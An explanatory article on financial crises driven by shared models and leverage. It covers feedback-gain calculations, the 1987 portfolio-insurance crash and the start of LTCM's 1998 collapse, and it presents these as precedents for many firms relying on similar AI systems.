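# Financial crises driven by shared models and strategies as precedents for AI

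## How firms that use the same method can move a market

Some financial crises begin, or become much worse, because many firms use the same quantitative method, hold the same investments or follow the same risk limit. A fall in prices that any one of these firms could absorb makes them all sell at once, which lowers prices further. Crises of this kind hit the US stock market in 1987, hedge funds in 1998 and 2007, holders of mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008, and UK pension funds in 2022. They are relevant to AI because many firms could come to rely on a few similar AI systems for trading or credit decisions, and might then also sell at the same time.

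### Leverage, collateral and price impact

Leverage is an investor's assets divided by the investor's own capital, or equity. Adrian and Shin (2008), in *Liquidity and financial cycles*, start with the example of a household that has a house worth 100 and a mortgage of 90. Its equity is 10 and its leverage is 10. If the house's value falls to 99, the mortgage is still 90, so equity falls to 9 and leverage rises to 11. The household normally does nothing about this.

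Banks and funds often buy or sell assets when price changes move their leverage. Adrian and Shin give the example of a financial firm with a leverage target of 10 that has just lost 1 on its securities, leaving it with securities of 109, debt of 99 and equity of 10. Its leverage is now 10.9. To return to 10, it sells securities worth 9 and repays debt with the proceeds, so a loss of 1 leads to sales of 9. US data from 1963 to 2006 fit this pattern reasonably well. Household leverage fell when household assets grew, as it would if households did not adjust their balance sheets. Commercial banks kept leverage roughly constant. Leverage at securities dealers and brokers rose when their assets grew and fell when their assets shrank, which implies even larger sales in a downturn than a constant target does. Adrian and Shin attribute this to the firms' internal risk models and to the financial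 ratios they maintain for the sake of their credit ratings.

Lenders impose the same discipline from outside. A trader who buys a security can borrow part of its price by pledging the security as collateral. The trader must fund the rest, called the margin, with its own capital (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2007, *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*). These loans are typically very short, perhaps a day. If the security has lost value when the loan comes up for renewal, the lender demands more cash or securities, which is known as a collateral call or margin call. The borrower often raises the cash by selling part of the collateral. This is forced selling, in which a rule, a limit or a lender requires the sale, whatever the seller thinks the asset is worth. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) puts leverage on mortgage securities with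 the top credit rating at 60 to 1 in 2006. At that level, a price fall of 1.7% wipes out the borrower's equity.

How much damage a forced sale does depends on market liquidity, the ease with which an asset trades. Price impact, the percentage by which a sale of a given size lowers the price, measures its absence. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, summarise the empirical work on large orders in a square-root law:

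I = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here Q is the number of shares sold, V the number traded in a day, σ the asset's daily volatility and Y a constant close to 1. For a share with 2% daily volatility, selling a tenth of a day's volume lowers the price by about 0.6% on average, and selling four times as much doubles that drop.

Forced selling and price impact together produce what Danielsson and Shin (2002) call *Endogenous Risk*, which market participants create by reacting to prices and to one another, as opposed to shocks from outside. Their illustration is the Millennium Bridge in London, a footbridge that began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. When the bridge moved a little, everyone on it shifted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance, which pushed the bridge further. The movement thus coordinated thousands of people who would otherwise have been walking at random. Engineers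 later found that the sway grew only slightly as people joined until there were 156 on the bridge, then grew sharply with ten more.

Danielsson and Shin argue that a market behaves like the bridge when traders react to prices and their reactions move prices. They accept that when traders hold diverse positions, a risk manager can treat price movements much like the spins of a roulette wheel, which no bet affects. When most traders hold similar positions or follow similar strategies, trading is closer to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. In later work with Zigrand, they describe the feedback as "hardwired into the system", whereas the common explanation is that markets swing because investors are fickle.

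### Five things that firms can share

Firms that use the same method may share a model, a trading rule, a position, a risk limit or a supplier of judgements, and each kind of sharing has different consequences.

A shared model is a quantitative method that many firms use, in the same or nearly the same form, to value assets or measure risk. These firms draw the same conclusion from the same data, so new data that makes an asset look overpriced to one firm makes it look overpriced to all of them. A valuation is only an opinion, though, and firms may act on it at different times or not at all.

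A trading rule leaves no room for judgment, because it turns a price directly into an order. Portfolio insurance, a technique for capping the losses on a share portfolio, was such a rule. Its users sold shares after prices fell and bought after prices rose. Firms that follow the same rule will sell together even if they disagree about what the shares are worth.

Firms can also arrive at the same position by different reasoning. A crowded trade is a position held by so many similar investors that they cannot all leave it without moving the price against themselves. *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) proves that, in a model of firms with overlapping portfolios, additional sales by some firms can raise the leverage of the others but never lower it. These sales can therefore bring firms closer to their leverage limits even if those firms have not traded.

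A common risk limit can make firms with different holdings sell at the same time. Banks commonly limit their value-at-risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, and a rise in market volatility pushes many of them over the limit in the same week. The sales can spread beyond the market where the trouble began. In the model in *Vulnerable Banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2011), a bank that must shrink sells the same proportion of every asset it owns, so a loss on one asset lowers the prices of unrelated assets.

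Finally, firms can buy their judgements from the same supplier, such as a credit-rating agency, which rates how likely a borrower is to repay. When a bond loses its high rating, every investor whose mandate permits only highly rated bonds has to sell it. Firms that buy the ratings may have no model of their own, and they have little chance of finding an error in the agency's.

These categories overlap, but they are not equally dangerous, and a shared model on its own may do little harm. The best evidence is a simulation by Thurner and colleagues, in which ten funds trade one asset against "noise traders", who buy and sell nearly at random. All ten funds use the same fixed estimate of the asset's value and buy when the price is below it, differing only in how aggressively they buy. When the funds cannot borrow, their buying makes the price slightly steadier than it would be with the noise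 traders alone. When they can borrow up to a leverage of 10, large falls become far more common. A fund at its limit has to sell as the price drops, and the largest falls all occur when at least one fund is at the limit. The noise traders' orders just before a crash are not unusual.

Both runs use the same valuation method, so the method cannot explain the difference between them. Borrowing is also not enough without a sale. Thurner and colleagues note that the feedback would disappear if funds never sold into a falling market and a failed fund handed its shares to a bank that kept them.

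However, the simulation makes sharing a model look safer by assuming that the funds' estimate of value is right. The estimate is right because the noise traders' demand is set to drift back towards the same figure. Investors who all relied on a wrong estimate could discover the error and sell at the same time, even if none of them had borrowed. Sharing a model is fairly safe when the model is roughly right and its users are not forced to sell.

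### The feedback gain

A short calculation shows how the pieces combine. Suppose that a group of firms holds assets A in one market with target leverage L. Its equity is A/L. The price now falls by a small fraction x, so the assets are worth A(1 − x) and equity has dropped to A/L − Ax. At the target leverage the group can hold only L times its equity, which is A − LAx. The difference between what it holds and what it may hold is what it has to sell:

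A(1 − x) − (A − LAx) = A(L − 1)x

If each dollar of sales lowers the price by a fraction k, these sales cause a further fall of kA(L − 1)x. The feedback gain, written g, is this further fall as a fraction of the original one:

g = kA(L − 1)

The further fall forces more sales, which lower the price by g²x, then g³x, and so on. For small moves and g below 1 the series x + gx + g²x + … adds up to

total fall = x/(1 − g)

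This is the one-asset version of the model in Greenwood and colleagues' *Vulnerable Banks*, which uses matrices to track many banks and many assets.

If a group of firms has $100bn of assets and leverage of 5, and each $1bn of sales lowers the price by 0.2%, a 1% fall in the price forces the group to sell $100bn × 4 × 1% = $4bn. Those sales lower the price by another 0.8%, so g is 0.8 and the total fall is 1%/(1 − 0.8) = 5%. By the end, the group has sold $20bn. If firms holding only half of the assets follow the rule and the others do not trade, g is 0.4 and the total fall is about 1.7%. The feedback then adds about 0.7 percentage points to the initial fall instead of 4, a reduction of five-sixths.

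| Assets that follow the rule | Target leverage | g | Total fall after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 1 (no debt) | 0 | 1% |
| $100bn | 3 | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| $50bn | 5 | 0.4 | 1.7% |
| $100bn | 5 | 0.8 | 5% |
| $100bn | 6 | 1.0 | no finite total |

The last two rows differ by one step of leverage. When g is near 1, a market can look sound, as the bridge did with 156 people on it, even though one modest change would leave prices with no floor.

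The formula does not include the number of firms. Greenwood and colleagues likewise note that, in their own model, splitting a bank into many smaller ones with the same assets and leverage does not change the forced sales. A hundred small funds that follow one rule are as dangerous as one fund of their combined size, but a supervisor who examines them one at a time will see only small funds.

In the same model, similarity between firms sometimes helps, so making them as different as possible is not always best. If the worst losses fall on assets that are hard to sell, banks that all hold a bit of everything can meet part of the need for cash from their liquid assets, whereas a specialist bank would have to sell off illiquid ones. If the losses fall mainly on liquid assets, it is better to keep the illiquid ones in separate banks, so that they don't get sold to cover those losses.

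### What the formula leaves out

The constant k depends on how buyers respond to falling prices. The buyer in a forced sale is usually an investor without debt who wants more of the asset when it is cheaper. Adrian, Borowiecki and Tepper (2014), in *A Leverage-Based Measure of Financial Instability*, model these buyers directly and calculate when leveraged investors' sales overwhelm their demand. In one example, the margin is 10%, which means leverage of 10, and unleveraged investors want 1% more units for each 1% fall in price. The market then becomes unstable once the leveraged investors' equity reaches 1% of its total size. The formula for g gives the same threshold. With that equity, leveraged investors hold 10% of the market and the buyers hold 90%, so k = 1/0.9 and g = 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1. Neither calculation includes new money from outside, such as from a central bank or a rich investor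 attracted by the low price, which can stop the series after a round or two.

Greenwood and colleagues find that letting banks sell gradually makes no difference to cumulative losses, but this follows from their assumption that price impact is strictly proportional to sales. In real markets, selling slowly reduces losses. The square-root law holds only when a seller trades slowly enough for new buy orders to arrive between trades, and Caccioli and colleagues give a fifth of trading volume as a typical ceiling on the seller's share. Researchers disagree about how much of the price fall remains once the selling stops, but a firm that had to sell at the bottom has lost its money either way.

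The most serious omission is that k and L change during a crisis, and both changes make the fall in price worse. When sales become comparable to normal trading volume, volatility rises, buyers withdraw and price impact grows well beyond the square-root estimate. Lenders also respond to volatile prices by demanding more margin, which Brunnermeier and Pedersen call a "margin spiral" to distinguish it from the "loss spiral" that g roughly describes. In October 1987 the margin on a stock-index futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell the index at a later date) rose from $5,000 to $15,000. In the worked example, if lenders cut the permitted leverage from 5 to 4, the group would have to sell $20bn before the price had moved, and those sales alone would lower it by 4%.

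A single firm's own selling can trap it in the same way. Caccioli and colleagues show that when a leveraged firm starts selling, its leverage rises, whatever the size of the position, because the first shares sold have a disproportionate effect on the price. Its leverage falls again only if the initial leverage, multiplied by the price impact of selling the whole position, is below 1.5. If selling everything would lower the price by more than about 17%, a fund with leverage of 9 is therefore likely to go bankrupt trying to get out. Accounts that value the position at the latest market price do not show this risk.

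For these reasons, g is a guide to how fragile a market is but a poor forecast of how far it will fall. In the one large application in *Vulnerable Banks*, Greenwood and colleagues took the balance sheets of 90 European banks in 2011 and imposed a 50% loss on the government bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The direct loss was 40% of the banks' combined equity. One round of forced sales added another 245%, even though the calculation capped each bank's sales at its total assets. This figure is hard to take literally, because the calculation assumes that price impact stays proportional to sales however large they are and is the same for all 42 asset classes. The ranking of the banks was more informative, although the evidence is only suggestive because the sample was small. Among the 49 listed banks with complete data, those more exposed to other banks' forced sales had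 suffered larger falls in their share prices in 2010 and 2011, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

A regulatory limit on leverage protects the individual lender and borrower, but it also forces the sale. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) describes the same loop running in reverse in good times, when rising prices make assets look safer, limits loosen and investors borrow to buy more. Much of A and L builds up in those years, when nobody is forced to sell.

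### The episodes by date

- **October 1987:** users of portfolio insurance sell into the US stock-market crash.
- **Summer and autumn 1998:** the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and its imitators try to leave the same leveraged trades.
- **August 2007:** quantitative equity funds with overlapping portfolios lose heavily within days.
- **1998 and 2007–2008:** value-at-risk limits push banks to cut their positions as volatility rises.
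- **2007–2008:** mortgage securities collapse after investors have relied on similar default models and the same few rating agencies.
- **September 2022:** collateral calls force UK pension funds to sell government bonds.

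## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 was 12.8%. By October 1987 pension funds and other institutions had placed $60bn to $90bn of shares under portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling by formula as prices fell. They sold heavily that day, though far less than the formula required. Economists and regulators disagreed about how much of the crash these sales explain.

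### How to make a put option out of futures

A put option on a share index gives its owner the right to sell the index at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. An investor who owns the index at 100 and a one-year put with a strike of 100 will have at least 100 at the end of the year, less the cost of the put. Large funds found it hard to buy enough puts because the limits on how many index options one investor could hold were much tighter than those on futures.

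Portfolio insurers replicated a put option through trading instead of buying one. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had shown in 1973 that an investor can reproduce an option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding of shares and cash. In a 1980 article, the economist Hayne Leland proposed using this method to protect portfolios. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) describes the article as apparently the first to use the term "portfolio insurance" in this sense. Leland, John O'Brien and Mark Rubinstein founded the firm that became the leading seller of the method.

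The calculation starts from the put's delta, the amount by which its value changes when the index rises by one point. With an interest rate of zero, the Black-Scholes formula gives

delta = N(d₁) − 1, where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

Here S is the index, K the strike, T the time left in years, σ the volatility and N the cumulative normal distribution. For a one-year put with a strike of 100 and volatility of 16%, d₁ is 0.08 when the index stands at 100, and delta is −0.47. If the index falls by one point, the put gains 0.47 points. An investor who has sold index futures covering 47% of the portfolio makes the same gain on the futures. If the index drops quickly to 90, delta becomes −0.72, so the investor has to sell more futures to cover 72% of the portfolio. At 80, the futures have to cover 91%. When the index rises, the investor buys futures back.

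Selling after falls and buying after rises loses a little money each time, and these losses are the price of the protection. If volatility does turn out to be 16%, they total about 6.4% of the portfolio's starting value over the year, which is the put's value under the formula.

Going from 47% to 72% means selling a quarter of the shares, or the equivalent in futures. If $60bn of shares are insured this way, a 10% fall in the market requires sales of about $13.5bn at the lower price, and if $90bn are insured, about $20bn.

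In *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988), Rubinstein conceded that the method required low transaction costs and continuous prices, and wrote that the crash had undermined both. Continuous prices matter because the investor has to trade at intermediate prices as the market moves. Suppose the index jumps from 100 to 80 with no trading in between. The put in the example gains about 14 points, but futures covering 47% of the portfolio gain only 9.4. Selling more futures at 80 does not recover the difference.

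Both preconditions are reasonable for one fund in a large market but doubtful when many funds use the method, because their combined sales raise the cost of trading and open gaps in the price. The formula takes the price as given, so it leaves out the feedback gain. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash and was chaired by the banker Nicholas Brady, wrote of an "illusion of liquidity" that led insurers to adopt strategies the market could not support.

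The illusion may also have encouraged funds to buy more shares. Insured assets more than quadrupled during 1987, and the task force found that pension managers who adopted insurance typically put more into shares, expecting to get out quickly if prices fell. The effect on the level of the market was probably small. *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Miller, Hawke and colleagues, 1988), prepared for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the main index futures traded, allowed for a shift of as much as $30bn into shares, which would have been less than 5% of the rise in US share values between January and August.

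The danger was known before the crash. In *October 1987, A Retrospective* (Phelan, 2007), the former chairman of the New York Stock Exchange recalled that the exchange had known since about 1985 that major institutions were using portfolio insurance. On 6 October 1987 David Ruder, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, asked in a speech whether computerised trading could set off cascading sales and end in "a dramatic market collapse". The Los Angeles Times' *Index Futures-Stock Link Spurs Volatility* reported that Ruder had expected to have months to think about the question. The *Wall Street Journal* published a similar warning about portfolio insurance on 12 October. Investors could not learn from these warnings how much selling to expect, or at what prices.

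### From Wednesday to Friday

Futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, traded in Chicago, and the shares traded in New York. Index arbitrageurs kept the two prices close together. When portfolio insurers' sales pushed futures below the value of the shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold the shares through DOT, a New York Stock Exchange system that could send orders for a whole basket of shares at once. Selling that began in Chicago reached New York within minutes.

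The decline began on the morning of Wednesday 14 October, when the US government announced a trade deficit about $1.5bn larger than markets had expected, which pushed up interest rates. Members of a congressional committee also proposed to abolish tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and traders sold the shares of likely targets. Around midday the Dow fell another 45 points, a drop the task force attributed mainly to portfolio insurers. They sold futures, and arbitrageurs passed the selling on to the stock market in New York. On Thursday the Dow lost 53 points in the last half hour of trading. On Friday it lost 108, its largest one-day fall in points until then.

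By then the market was down 10%. The task force estimated that an insurer following a typical model would sell more than 20% of a portfolio after such a fall, a slightly milder rule than the one in the worked example. On the lower estimate of insured assets, that meant sales of at least $12bn. Insurers had sold less than $4bn, so they still had at least $8bn to sell on Monday, even if prices fell no further. One client had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday, and over the weekend the adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

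Other traders could see that the portfolio insurers were falling behind on the selling their strategies required. Some hedge funds, investment banks and other active institutions sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had caught up.

### Monday and Tuesday

In the first half hour on Monday, a few portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to almost $400m of shares. In New York, each share had a specialist, a dealer obliged to keep its trading orderly. Sell orders were so heavy that many specialists delayed opening their shares, some for an hour or more. The published index still used Friday's prices for those shares, so futures seemed to be trading at a record discount to it. Arbitrageurs ordered sales of shares at whatever price they could get, intending to buy futures afterwards. When the shares opened far below Friday's prices, the arbitrageurs discovered that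 most of the discount had never existed. They rushed to buy futures, which set off a rally that lasted about an hour.

Portfolio insurers then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11.40am and 2pm they sold about $1.3bn of futures and $900m of shares, and the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950. One client sold 13 batches of shares, each worth almost $100m, and stopped at about 2pm. Financial History (2018) reports that Wells Fargo, which ran portfolio insurance for General Motors, stopped selling at the same hour, although by one account it still had another 27 million shares owned by General Motors to sell.

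Prices recovered for less than an hour. DOT was running late, partly because the printers on the trading floor could not keep up, and arbitrageurs no longer knew what price their orders would get. Many withdrew, so the futures market lost an important group of buyers. Portfolio insurers kept selling futures, and the price fell to 20 points below the index. That discount made shares look expensive to potential buyers. The Dow dropped almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter and closed at 1,738. S&P 500 futures ended the day 29% lower.

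Before the market opened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash, and the Dow rose by nearly 200 points in an hour. The rise ended when portfolio insurers and other traders sold futures heavily. The New York exchange had barred securities firms from using DOT for their own arbitrage, so few arbitrageurs were available to buy them. Futures fell by 27% between 10am and 12.15pm, to a level that implied a Dow of about 1,400, although the Dow itself was still above 1,700.

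The crash also strained lending. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that Monday's price moves led to collateral calls on futures traders about ten times the usual size. Two investment banks had to wait until late on Tuesday afternoon for about $1.5bn from the Chicago exchange's clearing house, which collects and pays out gains and losses on futures. Unfounded rumours spread that the clearing house was about to fail. After telephone calls from the Federal Reserve, New York banks lent securities firms the money they needed. The market turned early on Tuesday afternoon, when several large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares.

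The task force assembled the insurers' trades from exchange records and a sample of large accounts:

| Day in October | Dow, change in points | Insurers' futures sales | Share of futures sales, market makers excluded | Insurers' share sales in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | −95 | $0.5bn | 14% | not given |
| Thursday 15 | −57 | $1.0bn | 19% | $0.3bn |
| Friday 16 | −108 | $2.1bn | 26% | $0.6bn |
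| Monday 19 | −508 | $4.0bn | 43% | $1.7bn |
| Tuesday 20 | +102 | $2.8bn | 38% | $0.7bn |

These sales add up to nearly $14bn, but the task force estimated that the formulas had called for $20bn to $30bn over the period. Part of the gap arose because people overrode the formulas. The *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, found that many firms abandoned or cut back the sales that their plans implied. Phelan remembered companies that "literally had to unplug their computers to stop selling".

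### The dispute over the cause

The task force concluded that bad news started the decline and that portfolio insurers, along with a few mutual funds facing withdrawals, turned it into a crash. They sold heavily and regardless of price, which encouraged others to sell ahead of them. The selling was also highly concentrated, with three insurers accounting for $2.8bn of Monday's futures sales.

Critics replied that insurers were a minority of sellers, but estimates of their share depend on what is counted. Insurers made 43% of Monday's futures sales if market makers are left out. Their sales of futures and shares together, nearly $6bn, were about 14% of the $41bn that changed hands in the two markets. Miller and colleagues put the insurers' futures sales at 20% to 30% of the value of all sales in New York, and Rubinstein attributed perhaps 12% of the change in net sold positions to insurers.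 None of these figures shows how far prices would have fallen without the insurers, because that depends on how much lower prices had to go to attract buyers for what the insurers sold.

The timing of the trades is more direct evidence about the cause. According to the cascade theory, insurers sell futures, arbitrageurs respond by selling shares, and the lower share prices make insurers sell again. CFTC staff checked this theory against trading in half-hour intervals and rejected it. On Monday, insurers' futures sales did not peak when futures were weakest, and arbitrage had largely stopped by the time of the final collapse. In the first half hour, a single group of mutual funds sold almost three times as many shares as all the arbitrageurs.

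The finding about arbitrage weakens the theory less than it seems to. The task force described arbitrage as a channel for other people's selling, and it found that the two markets behaved worst after arbitrage had broken down. Portfolio insurers could depress share prices without any arbitrage, because buyers in New York could see how far futures had fallen. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, puts more weight on the New York exchange's own failures. It argues that out-of-date share prices were the main reason for the discount on futures, and that the discount then acted as a signal to sell.

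Miller and colleagues also cited a statistical test by staff at the Chicago exchange, who looked for a link between trading by pension funds and securities firms and price changes over 15-minute intervals on 19 and 20 October. They found no reliable link. This is weak evidence against the task force's account, in which other traders sold before the insurers did, because prices would then fall ahead of the insurers' orders and a comparison within the same 15 minutes would miss the connection. Miller and colleagues accepted that fear of future insurance sales may have mattered at least as much as the sales themselves.

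A more serious objection is that prices did not bounce back. If forced selling had pushed shares below their value, bargain hunters should have brought them back up once it stopped. But on 26 October, a week after the crash, the Dow fell 157 points with no reported index arbitrage and ended the day only 55 points above its close on the 19th. The CFTC staff concluded that investors had changed their minds about what shares were worth.

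In a 1988 comparison of national markets, the finance professor Richard Roll found that those with little or no portfolio insurance had also fallen steeply, so portfolio insurance was not necessary for a crash. This comparison does not show how much it added to the American crash, because investors around the world were watching New York and each market's fall affected the others. London had lost 10% by midday on October 19, before New York opened. Tokyo fell only 2.5% that day, but much more the next day.

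Right after the crash, the Yale economist Robert Shiller sent questionnaires to investors and received replies from 605 wealthy individuals and 284 institutions. Only 5.5% of the institutions used portfolio insurance, but 10.2% had some policy of selling to limit losses, as did 10.1% of the individuals. Shiller inferred that much of the selling might have happened without portfolio insurance, since investors can work out for themselves that selling shares limits losses. About half of the institutions and a third of the individuals had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the few days before the crash. Shiller thought people were primed to expect a crash and took the previous week's falls as the start of one.

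The survey counts an institution with $50m the same as one with $5bn, so it is weak evidence of how large portfolio insurers' orders were relative to the market. It also cannot be used to separate the fear of a crash from the publicity about portfolio insurance that helped to spread that fear. Shiller acknowledged that the sellers of portfolio insurance may have made it more popular to sell when prices fall.

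On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the task force's conclusion. US shares would probably have fallen a long way in October 1987 without portfolio insurance, but portfolio insurers made the fall faster and probably deeper. The US General Accounting Office (GAO 1988) reported that most experts blamed a combination of causes and thought it difficult to isolate any one.

### Buyers who could not tell why others were selling

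Only about 3% of publicly traded US shares changed hands during the crash, yet US shares as a whole lost $1tn in value. Two theoretical papers argue that so little selling lowered prices so much because buyers lacked certain information.

Sanford Grossman's 1988 paper starts with the difference between a real put and a synthetic one. If many investors want protection and buy real puts, the price of puts rises. Everybody can then see from the price how much demand there is for protection, and investors with spare cash have a reason to hold some ready for a fall. An investor who creates a synthetic put by following a formula buys no put at the start, and so sends no such signal. Each insurer knows its own plan but nobody knows the total, so too little money is waiting when the selling begins. The history of the business fits this description. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* recounts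 that buyers of insurance signed up "in droves" while nobody tried to recruit investors to take the other side.

*Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes* (1990), by Gerard Gennotte and Leland, the co-inventor of portfolio insurance, added investors' inferences from prices to the explanation of the crash. In its model, most investors have no private information about the value of shares and infer that value partly from the price. A fall in price gives them a reason to buy, because shares are cheaper, but also a reason not to, because better-informed investors may have received bad news.

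In a simplified example, suppose that buyers will absorb a certain sale once the price is 1% below what they think the shares are worth. If they know that the seller is only following a formula, their estimate stays the same and the price has to fall by 1%. If they mistake the seller's motive and lower their estimate by 0.8% for every 1% fall in the price, each 1% fall creates a discount of only 0.2%, so the price has to fall by 5%, five times as far, before they will buy.

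The larger fall makes the insurers sell more, and buyers misread those sales too. With enough hidden insurance, there can be a range of prices in which a fall adds more selling than buying, so the market cannot settle there. A small piece of bad news that takes the price to the edge of this range can make it drop suddenly to a much lower level, where buying and selling balance again. This would explain why the Dow did not rebound after the forced selling stopped, since nothing in the model pushes the price back up quickly.

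The evidence that buyers made this mistake in 1987 is indirect. Many investors in Shiller's survey said they had reacted more to price movements on the day of the crash than to any particular news, as the model assumes. The SEC also believed that investors outside the portfolio insurance business could not judge how much selling the models still required, and that this might have made them less willing to buy.

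### Announcing the sales in advance

If hidden selling causes most of the damage, portfolio insurers could limit that damage by announcing their trades beforehand, an idea that became known as "sunshine trading". Buyers would learn that the seller had no bad news about the shares, and would have time to find the money. Miller and colleagues opposed restrictions on portfolio insurance but wanted faster and better information about insurance trades that had yet to reach the market.

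Announcing the insurers' sales in advance would also help traders who sell ahead of them. In October 1987 such traders already had a rough idea of what was coming, and their selling pushed prices down further. Whether an announcement helped the market overall would depend on whether it attracted more buyers than early sellers, and buyers would have more reason to come forward if they knew the full amount. An insurer cannot announce a single figure, because the amount it has to sell depends on how far prices fall. It would have to publish a schedule, such as a quarter of the portfolio for the first 10% fall in prices, and somebody would have to add up all the insurers' schedules. That would not have been difficult to organise in October 1987. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* reports that, in the CFTC's data on large traders, 12 securities firms and four portfolio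 insurers carried out almost all the index arbitrage and hedging for customers.

The exchanges instead adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. Many users also gave up portfolio insurance voluntarily. By spring 1988, insured assets had dropped substantially, and the remaining programmes gave managers more freedom not to sell futures when the discount was large.

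## Long-Term Capital Management and its imitators in 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund based in Greenwich, Connecticut, lost more than 90% of its capital between January and late September 1998. Unlike the portfolio insurers of 1987, it did not follow a formula that required selling after prices fell. It bought assets that looked cheap, bet against similar ones that looked expensive, and planned to wait for the prices to converge. In *Arbitrage* (2006), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie draws on interviews with the fund's partners and their rivals to argue that waiting failed because many firms had come to hold the same trades as LTCM, and when some of them sold, the rest lost money and had to sell too.

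The fund had considerable expertise. Its founder, John Meriwether, had run a famously profitable group of bond traders at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Its partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, whose option formula the portfolio insurers had used. It also employed Gerard Gennotte, who had modelled the 1987 crash with Leland, and a former associate director of the task force on that crash.

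### A bet on two nearly identical bonds

A convergence trade is a bet that the prices of two similar assets will move closer together. The simplest kind, which Meriwether's group had used at Salomon, involves two US Treasury bonds. Investors pay slightly more for the newest 30-year bond than for the one before it, because the newest is easier to sell. In the 1990s the older bond's yield was therefore higher, though seldom by much more than 0.1 percentage points. The difference should shrink once the Treasury issues another 30-year bond, because neither of the two is then the newest.

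Suppose a fund buys $1bn of the older bond and sells $1bn of the newer one short, meaning it borrows the newer bond, sells it and has to buy it back later. If interest rates rise generally, the fund loses on the older bond and gains about as much on the newer one, so its profit depends only on the gap between the two yields. When yields are around 5.5%, a change of 0.1 percentage points in a 30-year bond's yield moves its price by about 1.5%. If a gap of 0.1 points closes completely, the fund therefore makes about $15m before borrowing costs.

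A gain of 1.5% on $1bn would attract few investors, but lenders usually asked for margin of only about 2% on Treasury bonds, or $20m on this position. If the fund keeps another $20m in reserve, it has committed $40m of its own money. Its leverage is then 25 to 1, and a gain of $15m is a return of more than a third.

However, the gap may widen before it closes. If it reaches 0.2 points, the fund has lost $15m, more than a third of the capital it committed. At about 0.24 points, the fund has used up its reserve, and the next collateral call forces it to close the trade. An investor who could keep the trade open from that point would make about $35m when the gap closed. Lenders can also end the trade early by raising the margin from 2% to 4%, which would use up the whole reserve even if the gap had not moved.

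### What LTCM owned

*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the heads of the main US financial agencies, who formed the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, put LTCM's capital at $4.8bn on 1 January 1998. The fund had just returned $2.7bn to its investors without reducing its positions. At the end of August it held more than $125bn of assets against capital of $2.3bn, a leverage ratio above 54. Dividing those assets by the January capital instead gives a ratio of over 25.

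At the same date, LTCM also had futures contracts of more than $500bn, swaps of more than $750bn, and options and other derivatives of more than $150bn. These are notional amounts, used only to calculate payments, so they greatly exceed what the fund could lose. Its size relative to individual markets was a better sign of trouble, as a few of its futures positions made up well over 10% of all the contracts outstanding.

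Two kinds of trade produced about two-thirds of LTCM's losses. One was in interest-rate swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other a floating rate. The fixed rate is usually a little higher than the yield on a government bond of the same maturity, and the difference is called the swap spread. LTCM bet that swap spreads in the United States and Britain would narrow.

The other was in long-dated options on share indices. Banks were selling savings products that paid out when shares rose but limited the losses if they fell, and they bought options to cover themselves. By 1997 this demand had pushed the price of five-year options on the S&P 500 to a level that made sense only if the index's volatility would be 20% a year or more. Its volatility had been between 10% and 13% for several years. LTCM sold these options and hedged them with index futures.

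The remaining trades included Italian government bonds, mortgage securities, company takeovers, and the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that split the income of a single group 60:40. The trades had little economic connection to one another, and LTCM relied on that to limit its risk.

### From July to September

An early wave of selling came from Salomon, Meriwether's old employer, which the financial group Travelers had bought in 1997. Salomon's US arbitrage desk, which traded on price gaps of this kind, was down about $200m by June 1998, and on 7 July Travelers announced that it would close the desk. Salomon assigned the sale of the desk's positions to a department that did not have to account for the losses. Costas Kaplanis, Salomon's head of global arbitrage, told MacKenzie that this made the department sell faster, and that all the other funds with the same trades lost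 money. By the end of July, LTCM's capital had fallen to $4.1bn.

On 17 August Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its rouble debt, which surprised investors who had expected it to print the money. US shares rose that day. LTCM had little invested in Russia, but other firms had lost heavily there, and they sold unrelated positions to meet collateral calls. Rumours spread that the investment bank Lehman Brothers would fail. Investors worldwide moved into assets that were safe and easy to sell, which widened many of the gaps that LTCM expected to close.

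On 21 August the fund lost $550m as swap spreads jumped in the United States and Britain and a merger it had bet on fell through. In all of August it lost $1.8bn, or 44% of its capital.

LTCM could still finance its positions, and its trades now offered larger profits to anyone who could hold them. On 2 September, Meriwether faxed investors an estimate of the August loss and invited them to invest more. According to Merton, the letter was on the internet within minutes. During September, LTCM's trading partners demanded all the collateral they could get, and by the 21st a further fall in prices could have made the fund default within two days.

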